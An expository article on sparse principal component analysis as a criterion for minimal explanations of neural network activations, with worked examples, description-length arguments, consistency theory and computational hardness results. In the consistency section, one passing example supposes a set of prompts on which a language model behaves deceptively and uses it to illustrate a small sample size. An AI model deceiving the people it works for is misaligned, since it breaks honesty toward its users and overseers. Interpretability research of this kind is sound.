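# Sparse PCA as a criterion for minimal explanations of neural network activations

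## Activations, principal components and what an explanation is

Sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) is a statistical method that summarises many measured variables with a few new ones, each a combination of only a small number of the originals. Statisticians have used it on data such as gene expression readings and measurements of timber. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have a similar problem, because a single layer may output thousands of numbers for every word the network processes, and those numbers can be summarised in many ways. One way to choose, based on sparse PCA, is to prefer the summary that uses the fewest parts while preserving what the network does.

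### The activation matrix

A neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by parameters, which are coefficients set during training, and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, such as replacing negative values with zero. Each unit in a layer is called a neuron and outputs a single value. The layer's activation on an input is the vector of its neurons' output values. An image classifier produces one activation per layer for each image, and a language model produces one per layer for each token (a word or fragment of a word).

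Most language models are transformers, and a transformer's activations can be measured at several places. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) defines the main ones. The residual stream is a running sum that starts as a vector representing the token. Each block of the model adds to it the output of an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. The MLP has a hidden layer whose units each pass through a nonlinearity, and these units are neurons in the strict sense. The coordinates of the residual stream are not, because no such function acts on them one at a time. The claim that a description of a transformer "uses few neurons" can therefore mean different things, depending on which of these vectors the description is about.

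To study a layer statistically, researchers run the network on many inputs, record the layer's activations each time, and stack the records into a matrix X with one row per input and one column per neuron. Liu and Han (2026) use a typical version of this procedure in *ICA Lens*, though they study the residual stream and apply a different classical method, independent component analysis. They cut documents from a public text collection to at most 1,024 tokens, sampled a million token positions at random, and stored the vector the model computed at each position. For GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, this gives a matrix of a million rows and 768 columns for every layer. Each row reflects the context as well as the token, because the model processes each token together with the text before it.

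The next step is to centre the matrix by subtracting each column's mean, so that each entry records how far a neuron's activation is above or below its average. The covariance of two neurons is then approximately the average, over inputs, of the product of their entries. It is positive if the two tend to rise and fall together, negative if one tends to rise as the other falls, and close to zero if neither tendency dominates. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. With n inputs, the matrix of all covariances is S = XᵀX/(n − 1). Dividing the covariance of two neurons by the product of their standard deviations gives their correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1.

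A layer of four neurons is enough to show most of what follows. Each neuron has variance 1. Neurons 1 and 2 have correlation 0.8, and so do neurons 3 and 4, while any neuron of the first pair has a correlation of only 0.1 with any neuron of the second. The covariance matrix S is:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
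| Neuron 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Neuron 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |

Anyone looking at this table would describe the layer as two pairs of neurons, nearly independent of each other.

### Principal components

*Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) traces PCA to Karl Pearson in 1901 and Harold Hotelling in the 1930s, decades before computers made it practical for larger datasets. A component is a direction in the space of activations, given by a vector a with one coefficient per neuron. Its score on an input is the sum of the centred neuron values, each multiplied by its coefficient. The first principal component is the direction whose scores vary most across the inputs. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to all earlier components, until there are as many components as neurons.

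The variance of the scores along a is aᵀSa. Doubling every coefficient would quadruple this variance without changing the direction, so PCA fixes the length of a at 1. Maximising aᵀSa under this constraint, with a Lagrange multiplier λ, gives the equation Sa = λa. Its solutions are the eigenvectors of S, the directions that S scales without turning. Multiplying both sides by aᵀ shows that the scale factor λ is the variance of the scores. Software usually computes the components from the singular value decomposition of the centred matrix, X = UDVᵀ. U and V each have perpendicular columns of unit length, and D is diagonal, with non-negative entries in decreasing order. The columns of V are the components, the columns of UD hold the scores, and the square of the k-th diagonal entry of D, divided by n − 1, is the variance of the k-th component. The overall sign of each component is arbitrary.

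We can find the principal components of the four neurons by hand. Every row of S sums to 1 + 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.0, so multiplying the vector (1,1,1,1)/2 by S doubles it. The vector is therefore an eigenvector, with variance 2.0. The vector (1,1,−1,−1)/2 is also an eigenvector, with variance 1 + 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.6. These two components account for 3.6 of the total variance of 4, so their variance explained is 90%. The remaining 0.4 lies in the differences within the pairs, neuron 1 minus neuron 2 and neuron 3 minus neuron 4, at 0.2 each.

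Suppose an input raises neuron 1 by 2 and neuron 2 by 1 above their averages and leaves the other two unchanged. Both components then have a score of 1.5. Rebuilding the activation from these scores gives (1.5, 1.5, 0, 0), which misses only the difference between the first two neurons. (Ordinary PCA uses the same coefficients to compute the scores and to rebuild the activation; for sparse components the two sets can differ.) The scores are accurate but hard to interpret, because a change confined to the first pair appears equally on both components. A reader has to combine the scores to work out that neurons 3 and 4 stayed at their averages. Each component uses all four neurons, for a total of eight nonzero coefficients, and neither component corresponds to just one of the two pairs.

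Jolliffe and Cadima explain that the first q principal components give the q-dimensional approximation with the smallest total squared error, so no two-component description of this layer, sparse or dense, can explain more than 90% of the variance.

Dense components are sometimes easy to interpret. Jolliffe and Cadima apply PCA to nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component, which explains 78.8% of the variance, has coefficients of the same sign on all nine measurements, and they read it as overall size. The second, which explains 16.7%, contrasts the three length measurements with the six of height and width, an aspect of shape. But these nine measurements have names and were chosen by people who understood teeth. A layer has far more neurons, and they have no names, which is the first reason to look for sparse components.

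### How much variance explained can tell

In real networks, a few principal components often account for much of the variance in activations. In six open language models with residual streams of roughly 5,000 coordinates, 30 components account for 40 to 90% of the variance, according to *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026). These percentages describe a particular matrix of activations and can change a great deal with the choice of rows, so they do not by themselves show that the network is simple.

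*The Assistant Axis* (2026), for example, built one vector for each of several hundred roles that a model can play, and ran PCA on those vectors. Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, were enough to explain 70% of the variance among roles. The components of this "persona space" explained only 19.4 to 33.6% of the variance among the model's responses in 18,777 ordinary chats. Ordinary responses also differ in content and syntax, which these components largely leave out.

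*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a starker case. In GPT-2, the first principal component accounts for about 97% of a layer's variance over all tokens, but only about 4% when PCA is refit without the first token of each text. Nearly all of the apparent structure came from that token's very large activations, so the original component explains almost nothing about how the model handles the other tokens. The effect depends on the model. In Pythia-160M, another small language model, the same exclusion lowered the share only from 92% to 88%.

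The scale of individual neurons causes a milder version of the same problem. PCA on covariances favours neurons with large values, whether or not later layers make much use of them. Analysts can first divide each column by its standard deviation, which is equivalent to running PCA on correlations, but this treats all neurons as equally important, which may be no better justified. The choice makes no difference in the four-neuron layer, where all variances are 1. Variance alone is therefore not enough to establish that an explanation captures what a network does.

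### What counts as an explanation

Here, an explanation of a layer's activations is a short description from which one can approximately recover both the activations and the behaviour that depends on them. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) frames this as a communication problem, in which a sender transmits a network's activations to a receiver who must rebuild them within a tolerance ε. The message consists of a code for each activation and a decoder that turns the codes back into activations. The sender may set the tolerance on the reconstruction error or on the change in the network's loss, which measures how badly the network predicts. The best explanation is the shortest message that meets the tolerance, an application of Occam's razor.

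The second kind of tolerance fixes the weakness of variance explained. It uses the description's retained performance, which is how well the network still does its task when later layers run on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals. A direction that later layers ignore adds nothing to retained performance, however high its variance, while one that the output depends on may add a lot even if its variance is low.

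Ayonrinde and colleagues developed their account for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), now the usual tool for decomposing the activations of language models. An SAE is a small two-layer network trained to rebuild activations from a dictionary of directions. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the layer has neurons, but only a few are active on any one input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) explains that SAEs displaced PCA partly because PCA can't return more directions than there are neurons, while a layer may represent more features than it has neurons (the superposition hypothesis). In a replacement test described in the same paper, researchers put the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million directions into GPT-4, and its loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation.

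The word "sparse" has different meanings in the two methods. In an SAE, it means that few directions are active on a given input, though each of those directions may involve every neuron. In sparse PCA, it means that each component involves few neurons, though the component may have a nonzero score on every input. A "short" explanation therefore also means something different in each method. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 directions, of which 65 are active on a typical token, Ayonrinde and colleagues count about 1,405 bits per token. Each active value takes 7 bits, plus between 14 and 15 more to identify its direction. Sending all 768 coordinates at the same precision would take 5,376 bits, but this comparison slightly favors the SAE because its reconstruction keeps only 93% of the variance.

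Nearly all of that saving is in the codes, which the sender has to transmit again for every token. The sender transmits the decoder only once, so with enough data it adds a negligible number of bits per token. In sparse PCA the zeros are in the directions, which are part of the decoder. Over a large dataset, the total description is therefore hardly shorter with sparse components than with the same number of dense ones. Sparse components do, however, reduce the work a person has to do to find out what each component is made of. The argument from compression supports the general form of the criterion, which is to minimize length within a tolerance, but measuring length in neurons per component needs a separate justification.

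The criterion selects the description with the fewest nonzero coefficients among those descriptions of a layer's activations that keep enough of the network's performance. Investigators have to decide how much performance is enough, and a different decision can lead to a different explanation.

### Where the criterion comes from

The criterion has no known founder. Its statistical half grew out of a long effort to make principal components easier to interpret. Jolliffe, Trendafilov and Uddin (2003), in *A Modified Principal Component Technique Based on the LASSO*, credit Hausman in 1982 and Vines in 2000 with the central idea of giving up some variance for interpretable components. Hausman allowed coefficients to take only a few values, such as −1, 0 and 1, and Vines worked out a variation. Jolliffe and colleagues instead limited the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which forces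 some coefficients to be exactly zero without restricting the others to a few values. Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani (2006), in *Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, recast the problem as a form of regression and gave their method the name that is now common. They put variance ahead of sparsity where the two conflict. The criterion for networks likewise puts retained performance ahead of sparsity.

That substitution comes from interpretability research, where researchers routinely test a description by running the network on it. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) probably describes the closest method to sparse PCA in that field. The method factorises the MLP activations of language models into features, each a combination of neurons, and keeps only the largest few coefficients in each feature. But it requires every feature's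 strength on an input to be zero or positive and does not seek directions of greatest variance, so it is a different decomposition. Nobody appears to have published a large test of sparse PCA on the activations of language models. The case for the criterion therefore has to draw on statistics and on studies of PCA, single neurons and SAEs, and a result about any one of these is at most indirect evidence about sparse PCA.

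## Reasons to prefer sparse components to dense ones

A dense component and a sparse one can summarise a layer equally accurately, but people give four reasons to prefer the sparse one. It is easier to read, variance alone does not single out the dense directions, it takes fewer bits to state, and it can be easier to estimate from limited data. The last two reasons weaken as the number of recorded inputs grows, while the first two do not depend on sample size.

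### Reading a component through its neurons

A component's score is a weighted sum of neuron values, so one way to learn what the score measures is to learn what each contributing neuron responds to. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) needed about two minutes to interpret each direction they visualised in an image classifier. At that rate, interpreting the neurons in a five-neuron component would take ten minutes, and interpreting those in a dense component over a layer of 4,096 neurons would take more than 136 hours. Language models can now do much of this labelling, but nobody can name a component from a list of 4,096 labels and their coefficients.

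Looking only at the largest coefficients of a dense component is a poor substitute for using a sparse one. If all 4,096 coefficients have the same magnitude, any five of them account for about 0.1% of the component's squared length. Coefficients in real components vary more in size, but the omitted neurons can still reverse the sign of the component's score on a particular input.

An investigator can also name a component by comparing the inputs that score high on it with those that score low. This works for dense components too, but the resulting label doesn't explain how the score arises. A sparse component also gives the investigator that information, by showing which few neurons to change in order to raise or lower the score.

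Ayonrinde and colleagues set a related condition, independent additivity, under which a reader should be able to understand each part of an explanation separately, and the explanation of the whole should be the sum of the explanations of the parts. Dense PCA formally meets this condition, as does any method that reconstructs activations as a sum of directions. Sparse components have a practical advantage when they share no neurons, because a change to one neuron then changes only one score. If they overlap, the reader has to consider them together, however few neurons each one uses.

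The argument also assumes that individual neurons are interpretable, which depends on the neuron basis and not on sparsity. If a component has five neurons and each responds to three unrelated things, the reader must sort through fifteen meanings before naming the component.

### Rotating the components

Let V be the matrix whose k columns are the leading principal components. PCA reconstructs the centred activations X as XVVᵀ. Multiplying V by a k-by-k rotation matrix R, for which RRᵀ is the identity, rotates the k directions within the space they span. The reconstruction is unchanged, because X(VR)(VR)ᵀ = XVRRᵀVᵀ = XVVᵀ. Variance explained is therefore the same for every rotation, and so is retained performance, because later layers receive the same activations. *Sparse Principal Component Analysis via Rotation and Truncation* (2014) starts from the idea that, since all rotations represent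 the data equally well, one may as well look for the rotation that gives VR the most zeros.

In the four-neuron layer, the two leading components were (1,1,1,1)/2 and (1,1,−1,−1)/2. Adding them and rescaling to unit length gives (1,1,0,0)/√2, and subtracting them gives (0,0,1,1)/√2. These correspond to the two pairs of neurons in the covariance table. The score on each new component has variance (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8)/2 = 1.8, so together they account for the same 3.6 out of 4. The two scores have covariance (4 × 0.1)/2 = 0.2, so their correlation is 0.2/1.8, or 0.11.

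| | Dense pair | Sparse pair |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero coefficients | 8 | 4 |
| Variance explained by both | 90% | 90% |
| Variance explained by each alone | 50% and 40% | 45% and 45% |
| Correlation between the scores | 0 | 0.11 |
| Scores when neuron 1 rises by 2 and neuron 2 by 1 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 2.12 and 0 |

The sparse components have two disadvantages. An investigator who could keep only one component would do better with the first dense one, and the sparse scores are slightly correlated, so each carries a little information about the other. The advantage of the sparse components is that a change confined to the first pair of neurons appears on only one of them.

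When the variances differ, the dense axes are the only perpendicular directions within their subspace whose scores are uncorrelated. But there is no general reason to expect the quantities a network represents to be uncorrelated. A language model may well represent both that a text is in French and that it concerns Paris, and these are correlated in ordinary text. In the four-neuron layer, the density of the components comes entirely from the correlation r between the pairs, which is the weakest relationship in the table. The two leading variances are 1.8 + 2r and 1.8 − 2r, and for any nonzero r the directions are the same two dense vectors, whether r is 0.1 or 0.001. At r = 0 the variances are equal and PCA has no preferred axes within the subspace.

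Dey and colleagues found evidence that PCA's axes can miss meaningful directions. They built 28 artificial image filters that varied in the frequency, angle and phase of the edges they respond to, then checked whether several methods could recover these properties from the filters' activations. PCA found frequency and phase but missed angle, with either three or six components. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for scores that are statistically independent, found all three. The scikit-learn version of ICA that they used first projects the data onto the leading principal components, so the angle direction was probably inside the PCA subspace and PCA had only misplaced its axes. In the first layer of InceptionV1, a real image classifier, PCA with 16 components missed two of the seven properties they expected to find, while ICA missed none.

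The researchers judged the visualisations by eye and acknowledged that they might see what they hoped to see. ICA does not optimise for directions that involve few neurons, so its success is not evidence that sparse axes would do as well. The experiment supports only the claim that explaining the most variance does not make an axis meaningful.

Unlike in the four-neuron layer, even the best rotation of components from real data usually leaves many small nonzero coefficients. *A New Basis for Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (Chen, 2020) rotates the leading components until they are approximately sparse, then shrinks the small coefficients to zero. The shrinking moves the components out of the original subspace, so they explain less variance. Whether the sparsest rotation is unique depends on the data.

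### Counting bits

The preference for the shortest message is called the minimum description length (MDL) principle. In its simplest version, the two-part code, the sender first transmits a model θ using L(θ) bits, then transmits the data encoded with that model. An outcome to which the model gives probability q takes −log₂ q bits, so an outcome with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains that a more complex model makes the total message shorter only if it shortens the data part by more than its own extra length.

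Suppose a component uses 20 of a layer's 4,096 neurons. There are about 2¹⁷⁹ ways to choose those 20, so specifying them takes about 179 bits. At 16 bits each, the coefficients take another 320, for a total of 499. A dense component needs no list of neurons, but its 4,096 coefficients take 65,536 bits, about 131 times as many. With 8-bit coefficients, the ratio falls to about 97. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* warns that the choice of precision affects the trade-off between the two parts of the code. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* calls this two-part version of the principle "crude" and explains that it needs refinement for practical use.

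The sender saves 65,000 bits per sparse component only once, but under strict MDL must encode the remaining errors for every token. Suppose that 30 dense components leave 10% of the variance unexplained and 30 sparse ones leave 11%. If the errors are roughly Gaussian and spread evenly over the 4,096 neurons, encoding the larger errors takes an extra ½log₂(1.1), or 0.07 bits, per neuron, which is about 280 bits per token. After about 7,000 tokens, these extra bits cancel out the 1.95 million bits saved on the 30 sparse components. On any dataset of realistic size, the dense components would therefore be the better choice under strict MDL.

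Sparse components are preferable in this comparison only if small errors are not penalized, as is the case for errors within a tolerance. So on a large dataset, the case for sparsity depends at least as much on the tolerance as on the MDL principle.

### Where sparsity and description length diverge

Ayonrinde and colleagues applied MDL to SAEs because training for sparsity alone leads to absurd results. At a fixed accuracy, a larger dictionary usually allows fewer active directions per token. In the limit, the dictionary has a separate entry for every possible text, and exactly one is active at a time. This is as sparse as a code can be, but the dictionary has only memorised the data. A code takes at most about L₀(B + log₂ D) bits, where L₀ is the number of active directions, B the bits per value and D the size of the dictionary. For GPT-2 and texts of 128 tokens, Ayonrinde and colleagues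 report a code length of 13,993 bits per token for the memorising dictionary. They seem to have multiplied two terms that the formula adds, and adding them gives about 2,006. Both figures are well above the 1,405 bits of an ordinary SAE.

They fix an error tolerance and train a range of SAEs that meet it. They then reduce the precision of the codes until the error begins to exceed the tolerance, compute the length of each description, and keep the shortest. On MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, SAEs with small dictionaries and many active directions learned fragments of digits, some of them resembling dense principal components. SAEs with very large dictionaries and few active directions learned something close to whole digits. The SAE with the shortest description was between these extremes, and its directions looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The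 sparsest description was therefore not the most useful one in this case, though MNIST is a single small dataset and the researchers judged the strokes by looking at them.

They also worked out an example in which sparsity and code length can disagree. Suppose a layer represents two independent properties, A and B, each present in half of all inputs. An SAE can have one direction for each, so that an average of 1.0 directions is active and the code takes 2 bits. Or it can have three directions, for "A only", "B only" and "both". At most one of these is active at a time and the average falls to 0.75, so this version is sparser. But each direction is active a quarter of the time, and encoding the three separately takes about 2.43 bits. If A and B nearly always occurred together, the three-way split would still be sparser, and its code would also be shorter.

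The other case is a hierarchy, such as "animal" and "bird". Sparsity favours one direction for birds and another for all other animals, so that only one is active at a time. But sending "animal" first, and "bird or not" only when an animal is present, takes fewer bits.

A component over neurons can also have a shorter description despite using more neurons. A component that uses 40 neurons with coefficients equal in size, differing only in sign, takes about 321 bits to specify the neurons and 40 to specify the signs. The unit length fixes the common size, so the total is 361 bits, compared with 499 for a component that uses 20 neurons with individual coefficients. A plain average of all 4,096 neurons takes almost no bits to describe, although it is as dense as a component can be. A person can also easily understand it as the overall level of the layer, just as overall size was easy to understand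 for the fossil teeth.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes parsimony, the number of entities in an explanation, from conciseness, its length in bits. The paper points out that parsimony gives a complicated entity the same weight as a trivial one, and it treats the right measure of simplicity for interpretability as an open question. Cardinality measures parsimony. It approximates length in bits reasonably well when each neuron needs its own coefficient and its own inspection, but badly when a simple rule covers many neurons.

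### Estimating components from few inputs

The remaining argument is statistical. A sparse component is sometimes a better estimate of the true direction. Johnstone and Lu (2009), in *Sparse Principal Components Analysis*, study data in which each observation is a random multiple of one fixed direction plus independent noise in every coordinate. They prove that, with p variables, n observations and constant signal strength, the first principal component converges to the true direction if and only if p/n goes to zero. With too many variables, there are so many possible directions that some line up with the noise by chance, and PCA cannot separate these from the signal.

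To fix this, they keep only the coordinates with the largest variances and run PCA on those. This restores convergence even when p is much larger than n, provided that the true direction is concentrated in few coordinates. In one simulation with 2,048 variables and 1,024 observations, the true direction was a curve with three peaks. Ordinary PCA recovered the peaks but left noise in the flat parts. The sparse method kept 372 coordinates and reduced the average squared error about thirteenfold, from 0.00097 to 0.000075.

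How well PCA recovers a component depends on the strength of the signal as well as the numbers of variables and observations. *A General Framework For Consistency of Principal Component Analysis* (2012) shows that the first component's recovery depends on p/(nλ), where p is the number of variables, n is the number of observations, and λ is the component's variance. PCA's estimate converges to the true direction if this ratio goes to zero, and becomes orthogonal to it if the ratio grows without limit. *Consistency of Sparse PCA in High Dimension, Low Sample Size Contexts* (2011) identifies conditions under which PCA fails in this way and sparse PCA succeeds. It also finds a boundary beyond which even an "oracle" version of sparse PCA fails, so a sparse component still can't be recovered if its signal is too weak.

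Vävinggren, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, still give this as a main motivation, and consider dense components suitable only when observations outnumber variables. Datasets of language model activations usually have far more observations than variables. The GPT-2 matrix described earlier has a million rows and 768 columns, so p/n is less than 0.001. Tokens from the same document are not independent, which makes the effective sample smaller, but probably not small enough for the theory to matter. The theory matters more when rows are rare or hard to obtain. For example, 300 prompts on which a model behaves deceptively and a layer of 4,096 neurons give a p/n of almost 14.

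Two of the theory's assumptions also fit networks badly. The first is that noise is independent from one coordinate to the next. A network without random elements produces the same activations whenever it processes the same input, so there is no measurement noise. The other variation between inputs acts as the noise, and it is not independent from neuron to neuron. The second assumption is that the true direction is sparse in the coordinates used. Johnstone and Lu had reason to expect this because they first converted their curves to wavelets, coordinates in which curves with isolated peaks are known to have few large coefficients. Nobody has a comparable theorem for neurons. If the true direction involves most of the layer, discarding neurons makes the estimate worse.

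### Evidence in favour of dense components

The best experimental evidence for dense components comes from comparing them with single neurons, which are the sparsest possible directions. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared the principal components of each layer of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, with that layer's neurons, taking both in order of variance. They used activations recorded before each layer's nonlinearity.

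Dey and colleagues found that 42 principal components account for 80% of the variance in the first fully connected layer, while reaching the same share takes 2,782 of the layer's 4,096 neurons. They also removed components or neurons one after another and recorded how far the network's accuracy fell. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components reduced accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons.

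They also ran a user study with 22 participants. For each component or neuron, the researchers arranged images along its range from low to high. Participants saw this sequence next to a shuffled copy and had to pick the one that changed coherently from left to right. On average, they did better with principal components than with neurons in every layer, and the differences were largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

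PCA was certain to explain the most variance, since no other set of 42 directions can explain more, but the size of the gap shows a weakness in counting nonzero coefficients alone. The 2,782 neurons have one coefficient each, while the 42 components have 172,032 between them, so the count favours the neurons by a factor of more than 60. Yet describing each image takes 2,782 numbers with the neurons and only 42 with the components. At 16 bits per number, the components give the shorter total description after about 63 images. Counting coefficients is therefore a sensible way to compare descriptions with the same number of components, but it is misleading when one has 42 directions and the other has 2,782.

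The other two results are harder to interpret. A high-variance component carries more of the activation than any one neuron, so removing it is a larger intervention. Higher variance may also have helped participants in the user study, because images at the two ends of a high-variance direction are likely to differ more visibly. Recognising that a sequence is orderly is also easier than identifying what it shows.

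An earlier experiment on the same architecture, AlexNet, found evidence in favour of individual neurons. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) tested how well single units detect labelled visual concepts, then repeated the test after randomly rotating the layer's axes. The further the axes were rotated away from the neurons, the less interpretable the directions became. This is compatible with the finding of Dey and colleagues, because neurons can be better than random directions at detecting nameable concepts and still be worse than principal components at capturing the main ways in which a layer varies. Neither experiment tested components of 10 or 50 neurons, the sizes sparse PCA would produce. Dey and colleagues give good reason not to insist on one neuron per component, but they do not show that a component needs all 4,096.

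Work on SAEs offers a different defence of density, but it is easy to misapply here. Some SAE directions, or latents, are active on a large share of tokens, and researchers had suspected that these were by-products of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, 2025) call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. They took an SAE for a late layer of Google's small Gemma 2 2B model, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on the remainder. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of other latents, dense latents reappeared. The density therefore reflects something in the model's activations and not just the training procedure.

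Some of these latents have identifiable functions. One group tracks the position of a token within its sentence, paragraph or text. Another raises or lowers the probability of next tokens that begin with a given letter, and this group makes up 20% of the dense latents in the late layer. Removing certain others changes how uncertain the model's predictions are. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparser features.

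Sun and colleagues use "dense" to describe latents that are active on many inputs, not latents that involve many neurons. A latent that is active on 40% of tokens might involve five neurons or all of them. They did not measure which, so their finding is not evidence against sparse components. If anything, PCA and sparse PCA are better suited to a signal that is always relevant, such as token position, than a method designed for directions that are inactive most of the time.

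Sun and colleagues found that, in the layers they examined, a pair of latents pointing in opposite directions reproduced most of the first principal component of the residual stream, and these latents had no obvious meaning. They also caution that the dense latents may span the right subspace without lining up with the directions the model uses, because signals that are active at the same time can be recombined without harming the reconstruction. The rotation problem may therefore also affect a method designed to find interpretable directions.

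## How sparse components are defined and computed

### A single sparse component

The sparse counterpart of the first principal component is the direction of greatest variance among those that use only a limited number of neurons. If S is the layer's covariance matrix, the problem is to

maximise aᵀSa, subject to aᵀa = 1 and at most k nonzero entries in a.

From here on, k is the limit on a component's cardinality, q is the number of components, p is the number of neurons and n is the number of inputs. When k = p, the limit has no effect and the solution is the ordinary first principal component.

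For the four-neuron layer, we can try every choice of neurons. One neuron has variance 1. The best two neurons are a correlated pair, which gives the direction (1,1,0,0)/√2 and a variance of 1.8. A third neuron raises the variance only to 1.82, and all four give 2.0.

Once k neurons are chosen, their best coefficients are the leading eigenvector of the k-by-k submatrix of S for those neurons, which is easy to compute. Choosing the neurons is hard, since there are about 2¹⁷⁹ ways to pick 20 out of 4,096. *NP-Hardness and Inapproximability of Sparse PCA* (Magdon-Ismail, 2015) proves that the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast algorithm that works in every case. Such an algorithm would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast one.

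The proof starts from one of these problems, which asks whether a graph contains K points that are all linked to each other (a clique). Build a matrix S with a 1 wherever two points are linked and a 0 elsewhere. A clique of K points then gives a direction with K nonzero entries for which aᵀSa is K − 1. If even one link is missing among the K points, the largest possible value is lower. For three points, it is 2 with all the links and 1.41 with one missing. Anyone who could always find the best sparse direction could therefore also find cliques. (This S has zeros on its diagonal, so it is not a covariance matrix, but adding a large enough constant to every diagonal entry makes it one and raises the variance of every direction equally.)

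Chan, Papailliopoulos and Rubinstein (2015), in *On the Worst-Case Approximability of Sparse PCA*, showed that even approximating the best variance to within some small constant fraction is NP-hard. Finding several components adds a further difficulty, because they must be perpendicular as well as sparse, and these requirements interfere when components share neurons. Del Pia and Zhou (2026), in *Sparse PCA with Overlapping Supports*, proved that finding the best two such components is NP-hard even if the data vary in only two dimensions. They also give an algorithm that comes within any chosen fraction ε of the best variance and is fast in principle when the number of components and the rank of S are fixed. But their bound on its running time contains 1/ε raised to a power that grows with the cube of the number of components, so the algorithm looks unpromising for 30 components.

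These results all concern the worst case, and the problem may be much easier for the covariances of a trained network. Still, the results mean that an investigator who has found a sparse description usually can't prove that no sparser one would do as well.

Practical methods either replace the limit on the number of neurons with something easier or search without a guarantee of finding the best solution. The most common replacement is an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and pushes many of them to exactly zero. A semidefinite relaxation replaces the vector a with the matrix aaᵀ, drops the requirement that this matrix come from a single direction, and solves the resulting convex problem exactly. According to *Sparse Principal Component Analysis via Rotation and Truncation*, the computation time for this relaxation grows roughly with the fourth power of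 p, so doubling the size of the layer multiplies the time by about 16. Greedy methods repeatedly add the neuron that raises the variance most, and their first choice can be wrong. If the four-neuron layer had a fifth neuron with variance 1.5, uncorrelated with the rest, a greedy search for two neurons would start with it and never reach a variance of 1.8. Power methods repeatedly multiply a trial direction by S, keep the k largest entries and rescale. Starting from neuron 1 with k = 2, the first multiplication gives (1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1), truncation leaves (1, 0.8, 0, 0), and further rounds converge to (1,1,0,0)/√2.

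Many of these methods find one component, remove it from the data and repeat the process on what remains. This is harmless in ordinary PCA, where the best two directions include the best single one, but the best two sparse components may not include the best single one. Methods that compute all the components together therefore have an advantage.

### Where the zeros go

So far a component has been one list of coefficients, but a full description of a layer uses coefficients twice. The component weights compute the scores from the neurons, and the loadings rebuild the neurons from the scores. With the weights in a p-by-q matrix W, the loadings in a p-by-q matrix P and the scores in an n-by-q matrix T,

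T = XW and X ≈ TPᵀ.

Zeros in W mean a few neurons are enough to compute a score. Zeros in P mean a component contributes to the reconstruction of only a few neurons. Zeros in T mean only a few components are active on any one input, which is the kind of sparsity SAEs are trained to produce. Chen obtained sparse scores by running a sparse PCA algorithm on the transposed data matrix, so that the inputs took the place of the variables. On 12,000 small patches cut from photographs, the 49 components looked like lines and edges, while most of the ordinary principal components did not.

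In ordinary PCA, the weights and the loadings both equal V, the matrix of principal components. In sparse PCA they generally differ. Suppose a component of the four-neuron layer has weights (1,0,0,0), so that its score is the value of neuron 1. The best linear reconstruction of each neuron from that score uses that neuron's covariance with neuron 1, which gives loadings of (1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The score therefore carries information about all four neurons, although it is computed from only one. De Schipper and Van Deun (2019) note more generally, in *Revealing the Joint Mechanisms in Traditional Data Linked With Big Data*, that a zero weight does not imply a loading near zero.

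The difference matters a lot for a layer of, say, 4,096 neurons described by 30 components of 20 neurons each. If the weights are sparse, the components are computed from at most 600 neurons but can still reconstruct all 4,096. If the loadings are sparse, the components may be computed from every neuron, but they reconstruct at most 600 and leave at least 3,496 fixed at their averages, so later layers would receive a mostly constant activation.

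The AlexNet results of Dey and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many neurons sparse loadings would have to include. Explaining 80% of the variance in one layer took 2,782 individual neurons, so sparse components that explain as much must together include at least that many. PCA needed 42 components, and the same number of sparse components would have to include more than 66 neurons each on average.

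The earlier argument about reading a component through its neurons supports sparse weights, because it concerned the weighted sum that produces the score. An investigator who wants to know which neurons change when a component is removed from the reconstruction needs sparse loadings instead.

### Two objectives and a small example

The method of Zou and colleagues makes the weights sparse. In the notation used here, it minimises

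‖X − XWPᵀ‖² + λ Σⱼ‖wⱼ‖² + Σⱼ λ₁ⱼ‖wⱼ‖₁, subject to PᵀP = I,

where wⱼ holds the weights of component j. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a ridge penalty on the squared weights, and the third is the L1 penalty, also called the lasso, whose strength λ₁ⱼ can differ between components.

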